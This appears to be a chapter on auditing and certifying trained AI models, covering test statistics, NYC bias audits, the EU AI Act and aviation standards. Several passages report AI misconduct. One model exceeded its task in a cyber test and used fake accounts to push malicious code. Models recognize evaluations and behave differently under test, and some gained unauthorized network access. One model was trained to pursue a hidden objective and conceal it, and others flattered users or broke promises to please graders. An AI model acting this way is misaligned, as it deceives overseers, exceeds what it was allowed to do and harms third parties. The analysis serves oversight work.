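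But the comparison seems right for companies that give AI a job people used to do. If an Air Canada employee had told Moffatt over the phone that he could claim the discount later, the airline would not have escaped liability by showing that it had trained the employee well. It is hard to see why a customer who asks the same question on the website should have to prove more.

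## Auditing a trained model

Establishing what a model does, or what its developer should have known about it, usually requires examining it. An audit is an examination against a stated standard, preferably by someone who did not build the system. Auditors learn much less from a trained model's code than from the code of ordinary software, so their conclusions depend heavily on what else the developer lets them see.

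### Four kinds of access

An auditor who reads the source code of a tax calculator can check each rate, find a wrong one and work out which taxpayers it affected. The code of the bank's lending program is just as readable, but it doesn't show whether the threshold is 2.5 or 3.5. A large language model's code is even less informative, because it mostly describes how to multiply and add the weights. A developer could run the same training code on polite letters and on insults and get two very different chatbots.

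The code that people wrote is still worth reading. In the Tempe crash case, an auditor reading Uber's software could have found the one-second braking delay and the rule that discarded Herzberg's tracking history whenever her classification changed.

An auditor can find missing groups, wrong labels or private information in training data. The bank's six records would also let an auditor recalculate the threshold by hand. For a large model, nobody can work out the behavior from the data without repeating the training and testing the result. A competent reader of the 6,000 coding examples behind emergent misalignment would have noticed the security flaws, but before the experiment would have had little reason to expect that training on them would produce a model that praised dictators.

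Examining a model's outputs requires the least cooperation from the developer. The memorandum by Vought tells US agencies that lack access to a high-impact system's code, model or data to query the system and observe its outputs, or to send the vendor evaluation data and get the results back. The second method is weaker because it gives the vendor the test data. The memorandum warns elsewhere that a model trained on test data may look accurate in tests but perform worse in real use.

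The last kind of access is to the model's internals, meaning its weights and the activity they produce for a given input. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates that activity into thousands of patterns. Researchers try to label each pattern by looking at the texts that trigger it. A pattern can suggest what to test for, but finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence of safety, since the tools capture only part of the computation.

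| What the auditor sees | If people wrote the behavior | If training produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Usually settles what the system does | Shows the architecture, the training method and any written rules around the model |
| Training data | There is none | Shows gaps, errors and possible causes |
| Outputs | Confirm the rules at a few points | Measure how often a behavior occurs in the cases tried |
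| Internals | Nothing beyond the code | Suggest tendencies to test for |

### How much clean tests prove

Most audits of trained models rely on outputs, and a run of successful tests can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, that is 0.1%, or up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

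The tests also have to be independent. An auditor who rewords each of 30 questions 100 times has 3,000 prompts, but if the model responds similarly to all the rewordings of a question, the bound is closer to 3/30, or 10%, than to 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

The tests used in an audit also have to resemble real use. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are in a language that none of the testers used, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in 10% of them. That is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of all conversations, or 2,000 in a million. The chatbot could still have passed every test, and the failure rate calculated from those tests would be correct only for the kind of user they represented.

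### Models that recognize tests

Software can behave differently under test without machine learning. From about 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software used signals such as steering wheel position to detect a laboratory emissions test, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and others later found the code responsible. The code was decisive evidence because somebody had written it for this purpose. A language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary conversations without anyone intending it, in which case auditors have no such code to find.

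Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations. At that rate, an auditor who made ten runs would have had about a one in ten chance of missing this behavior.

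In one case, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. Repeating the same tests can't resolve the disagreement, because both explanations predict good behavior.

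The effect on the 3/n bound can be large. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests give any information about real use, so the bound becomes

p = 3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the model recognizes 90% of 3,000 clean tests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognizes all of them, the tests give no bound. An auditor can look for remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so nobody knows the recognition rate r precisely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

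A model may also behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that mistakes a real system for part of an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse.

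Records of past use avoid some of these problems, provided someone finds the relevant ones. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access, and found them only while assembling material requested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. This led Anthropic to search more thoroughly, through roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for review. At that scale, the company had to rely on its own model, Claude, to do most of the reading. The review found no further incidents of similar severity.

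### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires audits of some hiring tools, and these audits consist entirely of statistics about the tools' outputs. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

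The detailed definition in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers a tool only if it uses techniques that make a prediction or classification and "for which a computer at least in part identifies the inputs", their relative importance and any other parameters. An employer therefore needs no audit if a manager types in a rule that rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year, but probably needs one if software learned from past hires that career breaks predict poor performance.

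The rule is less clear when people choose the inputs and training only sets their weights, as in the manual credit scorecard. It joins inputs and importance with "and", so a lawyer could argue that a computer must identify both. The words "at least in part" suggest that the computer need only do some of this work. The history of the rule favors the broader reading. Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023) notes that the city dropped a further draft condition about refining the model with cross-validation or separate training and test data, and that this could bring less sophisticated tools under the rule.

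The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The hiring tool shortlisted 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 140 of 1,000 women (14%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.14 / 0.20 = 0.70. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's rules set no minimum, so the employer can publish the ratio and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone who sues for discrimination.

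An auditor must also compare combinations of sex and ethnicity, and some of these groups can be very small. In one of the city's examples, a tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women and 52% of white men, a ratio of 0.79. If one more of those women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they justify this and still publish the group's numbers and selection rate.

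This calculation doesn't depend on how the tool works, so it would be equally informative about the rule that the manager typed in. The definition was clearly written with learned behavior in mind and leaves that rule out, but the test attached to it would work for either kind of tool.

Another strength of the rules is that they require historical data, or records of the tool's use on actual candidates, where there is enough of it. The tool made those decisions about real applicants before the audit, so it couldn't have behaved differently for the auditor. The drawback is that any unfair decisions have already affected people. An employer trying a tool for the first time can use other employers' records, or test data if it explains where the data came from.

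For tools that give scores, the audit can miss disparities among the highest scorers. The auditor measures the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of those are men, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview.

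The schedule is a further weakness, because the rules require a new audit every year regardless of how often the vendor retrains the model. The audit also measures only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender, which is why *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it a "disparate impact study". The audit would not detect the age and disability discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges against Workday, or a penalty for career breaks that fell equally on men and women.

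*Null Compliance* reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audit reports. The missing reports may not be violations, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't easily check whether that decision is correct.

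In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit found enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

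### A search for a hidden objective

An auditor can easily calculate a selection rate, knowing what to count, but looking for a tendency that nobody has named is much harder. To test whether auditors could do this, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model a secret goal and asked other people to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

Researchers trained a model to give whatever answers the automated graders used in training would score highly, even when those answers were bad. They wrote fictional documents describing 52 biases that such graders supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents, then rewarded it for exploiting all but five of the biases. The finished model exploited those five as well, so it had learned a general goal and not just a collection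 of separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this goal.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, without knowing how it had been trained. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, much like a customer.

All three teams with full access found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious patterns, tried to provoke revealing answers, and searched the training data, which included the documents about graders. The fourth team did not find the objective. Prompting can turn up individual oddities, such as chocolate in a recipe that shouldn't have any, but the team had no training documents to show what connected them.

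The result supports giving auditors more access, though it is only one exercise, and a different fourth team might have succeeded. The other three teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. In follow-up work, researchers who already knew the objective got the model to reveal it using only prompts. They had the model write the user's side of a conversation, where its training in secrecy had less effect. Ordinary chat services seldom let outsiders prompt a model this way.

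The search was probably easier than a real one would be, because the training data contained documents that more or less described the objective. OpenAI's model mentioned goblins because of a reward, and its training data contained no document explaining that it should. An auditor looking for an accidental tendency may have to recognize it from many small clues, as OpenAI's staff did with full access and plenty of time.

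### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside auditors of the most advanced models have had very different amounts of access. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days of access to the model and its visible reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and could review and edit METR's summary.

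In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would act against their developer's intentions in high-stakes work. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. Its previous report had rated it "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but didn't.

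Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or its training. On that reasoning, the conclusion becomes less reliable with each more capable model, even if the company's safety work stays as good.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that the public version left out also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

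The same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. METR used this access to examine a different danger, that AI would speed up AI research too much for people to manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

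Deeper access made it harder for the public to check the auditor's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. When a British parliamentary committee asked about this, White (2026), head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied that the company could not provide the missing material and accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR could state its overall conclusions freely, and it said where redactions had affected its account, but readers still have to trust its judgment of evidence they cannot see.

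### When outputs may be enough

If the law depends only on a model's results, it is reasonable to ask why auditors should look inside the model. A driving examiner watches how a person drives and doesn't scan their brain. Disparate impact law likewise depends on whom an employer selects. Access to weights and training data is expensive, puts trade secrets at risk, and produces evidence that judges and regulators would struggle to interpret.

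This view is right about many ordinary duties. Suppose the bank must refuse no more than one in twenty applicants who would have repaid. An auditor could run the lending program on 2,000 past borrowers who did repay. If it refuses 70 of them, or 3.5%, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.035 × 0.965 / 2,000) = 0.008

or 0.8 percentage points, so the program is comfortably under the limit for people like those borrowers. Knowing its weights would add nothing. The auditor would do better to ask whether today's applicants resemble the past borrowers, all of whom had already passed some earlier check to get a loan. In New York, too, access to weights would not have helped the city find employers that kept quiet about their tools.

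Statistical testing works less well for failures that are rare and severe. A regulator can tolerate some wrongly refused loans while it gathers statistics, but it can't wait for a sample of the catastrophes that California's SB 53 is meant to prevent. A popular chatbot is used so much that even a very low failure rate matters, and ruling out such a rate before release would take millions of tests. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could pass all of them. Auditors may then have to rely on the model's training data and internals for any warning, even though they can't yet read them well enough to rule out a problem.

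Outputs alone are also not enough to fix a problem. In the hiring example with four companies, the retailer could measure how much the finished tool penalized career breaks, but finding the cause required access to the models and prompts behind it.

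## Conformity assessment of trained models

A conformity assessment must take place before anyone sells or uses a product, whereas an audit can take place at any point in the product's life. Engineers developed the strictest assessment methods for human-written software, and those methods depend on knowing which lines of code implement each requirement.

### From requirement to code to test

DO-178C, the standard for software in airliners, works this way. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept it as a way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. It is strictest at level A, which covers software whose failure could cause a crash.

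Suppose an aircraft maker needs a warning for pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. Engineers start with a general requirement to warn the crew, then break it down until a programmer could write the code without further information. The resulting detailed requirement is to sound the horn when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down. The programmer writes one line of code with two conditions. The project's records link that line to the detailed requirement, and the detailed requirement to the general one.

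The maker must also link the requirements to tests. At level A, the tests have to show that each condition can change the result by itself, and three tests are enough here.

| Altitude | Gear locked down? | Horn |
|---|---|---|
| 400 feet | No | Sounds |
| 400 feet | Yes | Silent |
| 600 feet | No | Silent |

The first two tests differ only in the gear, and the first and third differ only in altitude. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests of this kind. Ten conditions can therefore need as few as 11 tests, even though they have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.

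Reviewers also follow the links backward, from code to requirements. If they find a line of code that silences the horn when the flaps are up, and no requirement mentions flaps, either somebody forgot to write a requirement or the line shouldn't be there. Reviewers can find an unwanted function this way even if it never appears in a test.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the maker also trains a neural network to spot other aircraft on camera. The requirement might be to detect 99% of aircraft within 3 kilometers in daylight. Engineers can trace the code that does the arithmetic back to requirements, because people wrote it, but they can't do the same for an individual weight. If a weight is 0.0137, no one chose that value, and no reviewer can say what would go wrong if it were 0.0140. Because the weights can't be explained this way, a reviewer who applied the rule about unexplained code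 literally would have to delete the whole model.

Measuring how much code the tests run is also much less useful for a trained network. A typical network performs the same multiplications for every picture, so testing it on one photograph can run nearly every line of code and make the testing look complete. In a common design, each node passes on its total if the total is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A network with 1,000 such nodes has up to 2^1,000, or about 10^301, combinations of active and inactive nodes, and its output depends on which nodes are active.

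The maker could link all the weights together to the single requirement to detect aircraft. The records would then be formally complete, but reviewers could no longer use them to look for functions that nobody asked for. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) writes that it may be hard to describe fully what a system with learned behavior does "through flow-down of requirements". Flow-down is the step-by-step breakdown that produced the line about the landing gear.

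The UK Court of Appeal's comparison between weights and compiled machine code is less helpful for assessing safety. EASA and Daedalean, which develops aircraft vision systems, point out in a report that training differs from compiling because "the whole training process influences the output" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). An assessor who wants to know why a network misses gliders therefore has to examine the data and the training as well as the code.

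### Requirements on data and training

EASA's substitute is called learning assurance. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching checks going up the other. EASA (2021) adds a second V for the trained component, which makes a W. The main steps are:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the trained component from those for the aircraft.
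2. They collect, label and check the data.
3. They choose how to train the model, then train it.
4. They verify the trained model, and independently check the data and the learning process.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.
6. They check the result against the requirements for the component and then for the aircraft.

Tracing is still possible, but it now relies largely on the data. Suppose the camera system must work in four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and against three backgrounds (sky, land and water). If the plan requires 500 labeled pictures for each of the 60 combinations, the maker needs 30,000 pictures, and an assessor can trace every combination to its pictures and test results. If there are only 40 pictures of aircraft over water in haze at dusk, the assessor can see the gap before the system flies. A missing category is harder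 to notice. If nobody listed hot-air balloons, the records could look complete even with no pictures of them.

Good test results can't fully make up for this in aviation. Designers usually aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, so a safe design can't depend only on the network.

The method is also unfinished. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reported that the W-shaped process applied only to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, and not yet to reinforcement learning. The Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart wrote in a paper on military aircraft that current regulations and standards did not cover the shift from rule-based to data-driven methods. EASA proposed detailed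 specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a new version of its guidance for consultation in June 2026.

For factory equipment and cars, one source of guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assess the first class under existing safety standards. The second needs additional methods, which developers can identify, to give adequate evidence of safety. No known methods give adequate evidence for the third. The report also describes using a simpler, conventional component to keep the trained one within safe limits. Because the report sets no requirements, nobody can certify a product against it.

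ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a car works as designed but the design is inadequate. The car that failed to recognize a woman pushing a bicycle falls mostly under ISO 21448, because its code ran correctly and its weights were intact. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers set safety requirements for the AI system, derive data requirements from them, and build a structured argument that the evidence supports each safety claim. A carmaker claiming that its model recognizes people at night would need to show which pictures and tests support the claim, including for people with bicycles.

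### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

The AI Act applies a similar mix of requirements to many kinds of product. For example, suppose company A trains a model, company B fine-tunes it, and company C sells a hiring tool built on it. C must meet Articles 9 to 15 because hiring is a high-risk use. These articles cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

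Several of these articles suit trained models well. Under Article 9, which DATUREX reproduces, providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". C might decide in advance that the top fifth of its tool's ranking must include at least 90% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters would choose. This threshold specifies results and allows some mistakes, which a specification for a tax calculator would not. The Act lets C choose the number, as long as it is appropriate to the tool's purpose.

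Article 10 distinguishes explicitly between training and other methods. The version in the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, requires systems that use trained models to meet quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. For high-risk systems developed without training, the criteria apply only to the testing data. The regulation's preamble also lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks inherent to AI systems, so the legislators are unlikely to have thought that providers write all of that behavior.

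Article 15 is vaguer. It requires a system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. A strict reader could take consistency to mean that two similar CVs must always get similar scores, which few developers could guarantee for a large language model. A more workable reading is that measured accuracy must not fall much over time.

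### The technical file

C must also prepare a technical file with the contents listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. The file is the most likely place to find an assumption that the system follows written rules, because it must describe how the system works. The table shows what C might enter under the main items and what each item assumes.

| Item in Annex IV | Possible entry for the hiring tool | What the item presumes |
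|---|---|---|
| "General logic" of the system and its algorithms | The model turns a CV into a score, having learned from recruiters' assessments | A known method; written rules only on a strict reading |
| What the system is "designed to optimise for" | Agreement with those assessments | An objective that people chose |
| Relevance of the different parameters | Depends on what "parameters" means | Possibly written behavior |
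| Expected output and its quality | A ranking, with a minimum accuracy | A specification of results |
| Origin, selection, labeling and cleaning of data | Where the assessments came from and who wrote them | Training |
| Test methods, measures, logs and signed reports | Accuracy overall and by group | Measurable behavior |
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes | Lower scores after a career break | Behavior nobody wanted |
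| Changes determined in advance | Retraining each month within set limits | A plan for results |
| Monitoring after sale | Monthly check of shortlisting rates | Behavior that may change or surprise |

Annex IV asks only for the system's "general" logic, although it introduces the first four items as "design specifications", which sounds like conventional engineering. C can meet that requirement by truthfully describing how its tool was trained and how it produces a score, even if it can't explain why one applicant scored 71. The requirement would presume written rules only if it demanded the steps behind each score.

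The item on parameters is harder to interpret. Engineers often call a model's weights its parameters, and Annex VII of the Act seems to use the word in that sense when it gives assessors access to trained models. If the word means the same in Annex IV, C has to explain the relevance of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. It would make more sense to read it there to mean inputs and settings, such as years of experience or the cut-off for a shortlist. Annex IV applies its list only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", which gives C some room to argue for that reading.

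C's entry on optimization records the objective that B's staff set for fine-tuning, but the model may have learned to pursue something slightly different. Even if OpenAI had accurately stated what its graders rewarded in training o3, the file wouldn't have shown that late checkpoints would break promises to please a grader. The entries on tests and unintended outcomes are better places to record such a tendency, if somebody has looked for it.

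### Self-assessment or an outside body

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who carries out the assessment. For most of the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems. Under *Annex VI*, C takes three steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system, the set of procedures it uses to develop and monitor its products, complies with Article 17.
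2. It examines the technical file to judge whether the tool meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale match what the file describes.

None of these steps requires a new test of the finished tool. The evidence about behavior comes from tests already in the file, so a weak set of tests could get through all three steps without anyone outside C seeing it. C then signs a declaration that the system complies.

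Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has authorized to assess products. The provider may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or similar specifications adopted by the Commission. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, products that meet it are presumed to comply with the law, though an authority can rebut this presumption by showing that a product doesn't comply.

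The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out a sensible order for notified bodies to follow when investigating a trained model. They first examine the technical file and, where relevant, get full access to the training, validation and testing data. They can demand more tests, and must run adequate tests themselves if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. They can ask for the trained model and its parameters only when all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. By contrast, a reviewer under DO-178C works with the code from the start.

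An assessor may never see the model's internals, which can contain clues that a team that can only prompt the model would miss. If the training data don't meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. This remedy applies to trained systems, not to those built from hand-written rules.

The Omnibus also adds a list of codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers expert systems and systems based on search and optimization, while others cover machine learning for processing data such as images or text. There are also separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies, including AI agents. The EU therefore doesn't assume that a notified body that can check hand-written rules can also check a trained model.

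For AI in products such as toys and medical devices, the provider follows the procedure that already applies to the product, with the AI Act's requirements added. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), four specialists at Germany's national accreditation body, argue that this approach classifies risks without adequately considering those specific to AI. They also doubt that some of the procedures are suitable for assessing AI systems.

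Some product procedures let an assessor test a random sample of units from the factory, which makes sense if a few toys might have loose parts. But if 50 talking toys contain identical weights, an assessor learns little more from testing all 50 with the same sentence than from testing one. Trying 50 different sentences on a single toy would reveal much more.

### New dates and the first standard

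Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the main reasons were the late arrival of standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

EN 18286:2026 is the first harmonised standard for the Act. It specifies requirements for the quality management systems of organizations that provide AI systems, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) by CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that developed the standard. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on October 14, 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

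A company that follows EN 18286 can presume that its procedures comply with Article 17, which requires written procedures for such matters as design control, testing, data management and incident reporting. It gets no presumption that its data are good enough under Article 10 or that its model is accurate enough under Article 15. The Commission also requested standards on those subjects, and CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as part of a broader suite. Because EN 18286 covers only Article 17, a company that sells face recognition can't use it alone to avoid an outside assessment.

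Companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, don't get the presumption either. adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the international standard was not fully aligned with the Act.

### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's separate rules for machinery describe machine learning differently. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from January 20, 2027, requires an outside assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines that contain such systems.

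Suppose a factory robot has a camera that stops the arm when a hand comes near. The maker trained the camera's model on pictures of hands and then froze its weights. The model's behavior is learned but doesn't change once the robot is in use, so on a literal reading of "self-evolving" the maker could avoid the special procedure. Someone could argue that the behavior evolved during training and that the regulation mentions machine learning for this reason. The literal reading seems closer to the term's ordinary meaning, but it would exempt a model from the procedure even if it already failed to recognize gloved hands when the robot was installed.

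The regulation's safety requirements raise a similar difficulty. Makers must consider hazards that they can foresee as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behavior. A maker can plan for a robot to learn faster routes around a workbench. If the robot learns to pass too close to people's heads, that may be foreseeable but is hardly intended. Such machines must also not act beyond their defined task and movement space. This requirement works better because the maker can enforce it with a mechanical stop or a written limit on the arm's reach, without knowing everything the model has learned.

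Under the AI Act as it stood until July 2026, a machine with a high-risk AI component would have had to meet both these rules and the Act's requirements in a single assessment. The Omnibus then moved machinery to the part of the Act's list that already included aircraft and cars, where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. EUROGIP concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the Act.

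The Commission must instead add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect the AI Act's provisions, including those on data, testing, quality management and monitoring. These must apply by August 2, 2028. Unless the Commission acts early, machinery law will regulate self-evolving behavior for about a year and a half without an equivalent of the AI Act's detailed rules on training data. The Omnibus didn't remove the term "self-evolving", so the frozen camera model may remain a difficult case even after the new requirements apply.

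### What a certified process shows about behavior

A certificate for EN 18286 would show that a company has suitable procedures, but not what any particular model does. It is still useful evidence if good procedures make faulty models less common. Suppose 10 of every 100 models from companies with a sound process have a serious hidden fault, compared with 40 of every 100 from other companies, and that a final test catches 70% of faulty models and passes all the good ones. Among the models that pass,

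with a sound process: 3 / (90 + 3) = 3.2% are faulty

without one: 12 / (60 + 12) = 16.7% are faulty

A buyer would have good reason to prefer the first group, although the certificate can't show which three models are bad. The figures are invented, and regulators will struggle to find real figures until companies have used the standard for some years.

DO-178C has the same limitation to some degree, since it also relies heavily on following a process. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software broadly met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe, and tracing every line of code back to them couldn't have corrected them. Even so, investigators could establish what the software was supposed to do and which rule had moved the tail. Investigators of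 a trained model would have far fewer written requirements and rules to examine.

Assessors of a trained model would depend more on records of how the developer built it. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried to certify EmoPy, an open-source system that recognizes emotions in faces, using an assessment catalogue from the German research organization Fraunhofer. They chose EmoPy partly because its code was public, fairly short and well documented. But it no longer had an active development team, so they had to rely on old documentation and answers from its former developers. They concluded that complete documentation is important, and found the catalogue helpful for organizing the work but slow to use. A team reviewing conventional software would also have difficulty without the developers, but it could recover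 the rules from the code.

A developer can have good procedures and still omit a crucial test. An assessor who checked only that OpenAI had a Model Spec and pre-release tests might reasonably have approved the process that produced the flattering GPT-4o update.

A stricter assessor could have used the half of aviation's method that still works for trained models. Developers can't trace a requirement to the code in a trained model, but they can still link it to a test. If OpenAI had made a table listing every principle in its Model Spec next to the tests for it, the row on flattery would have been empty, and someone could have noticed before the release. The table would not have revealed the problem with goblins, because nobody had thought to write a requirement about them.
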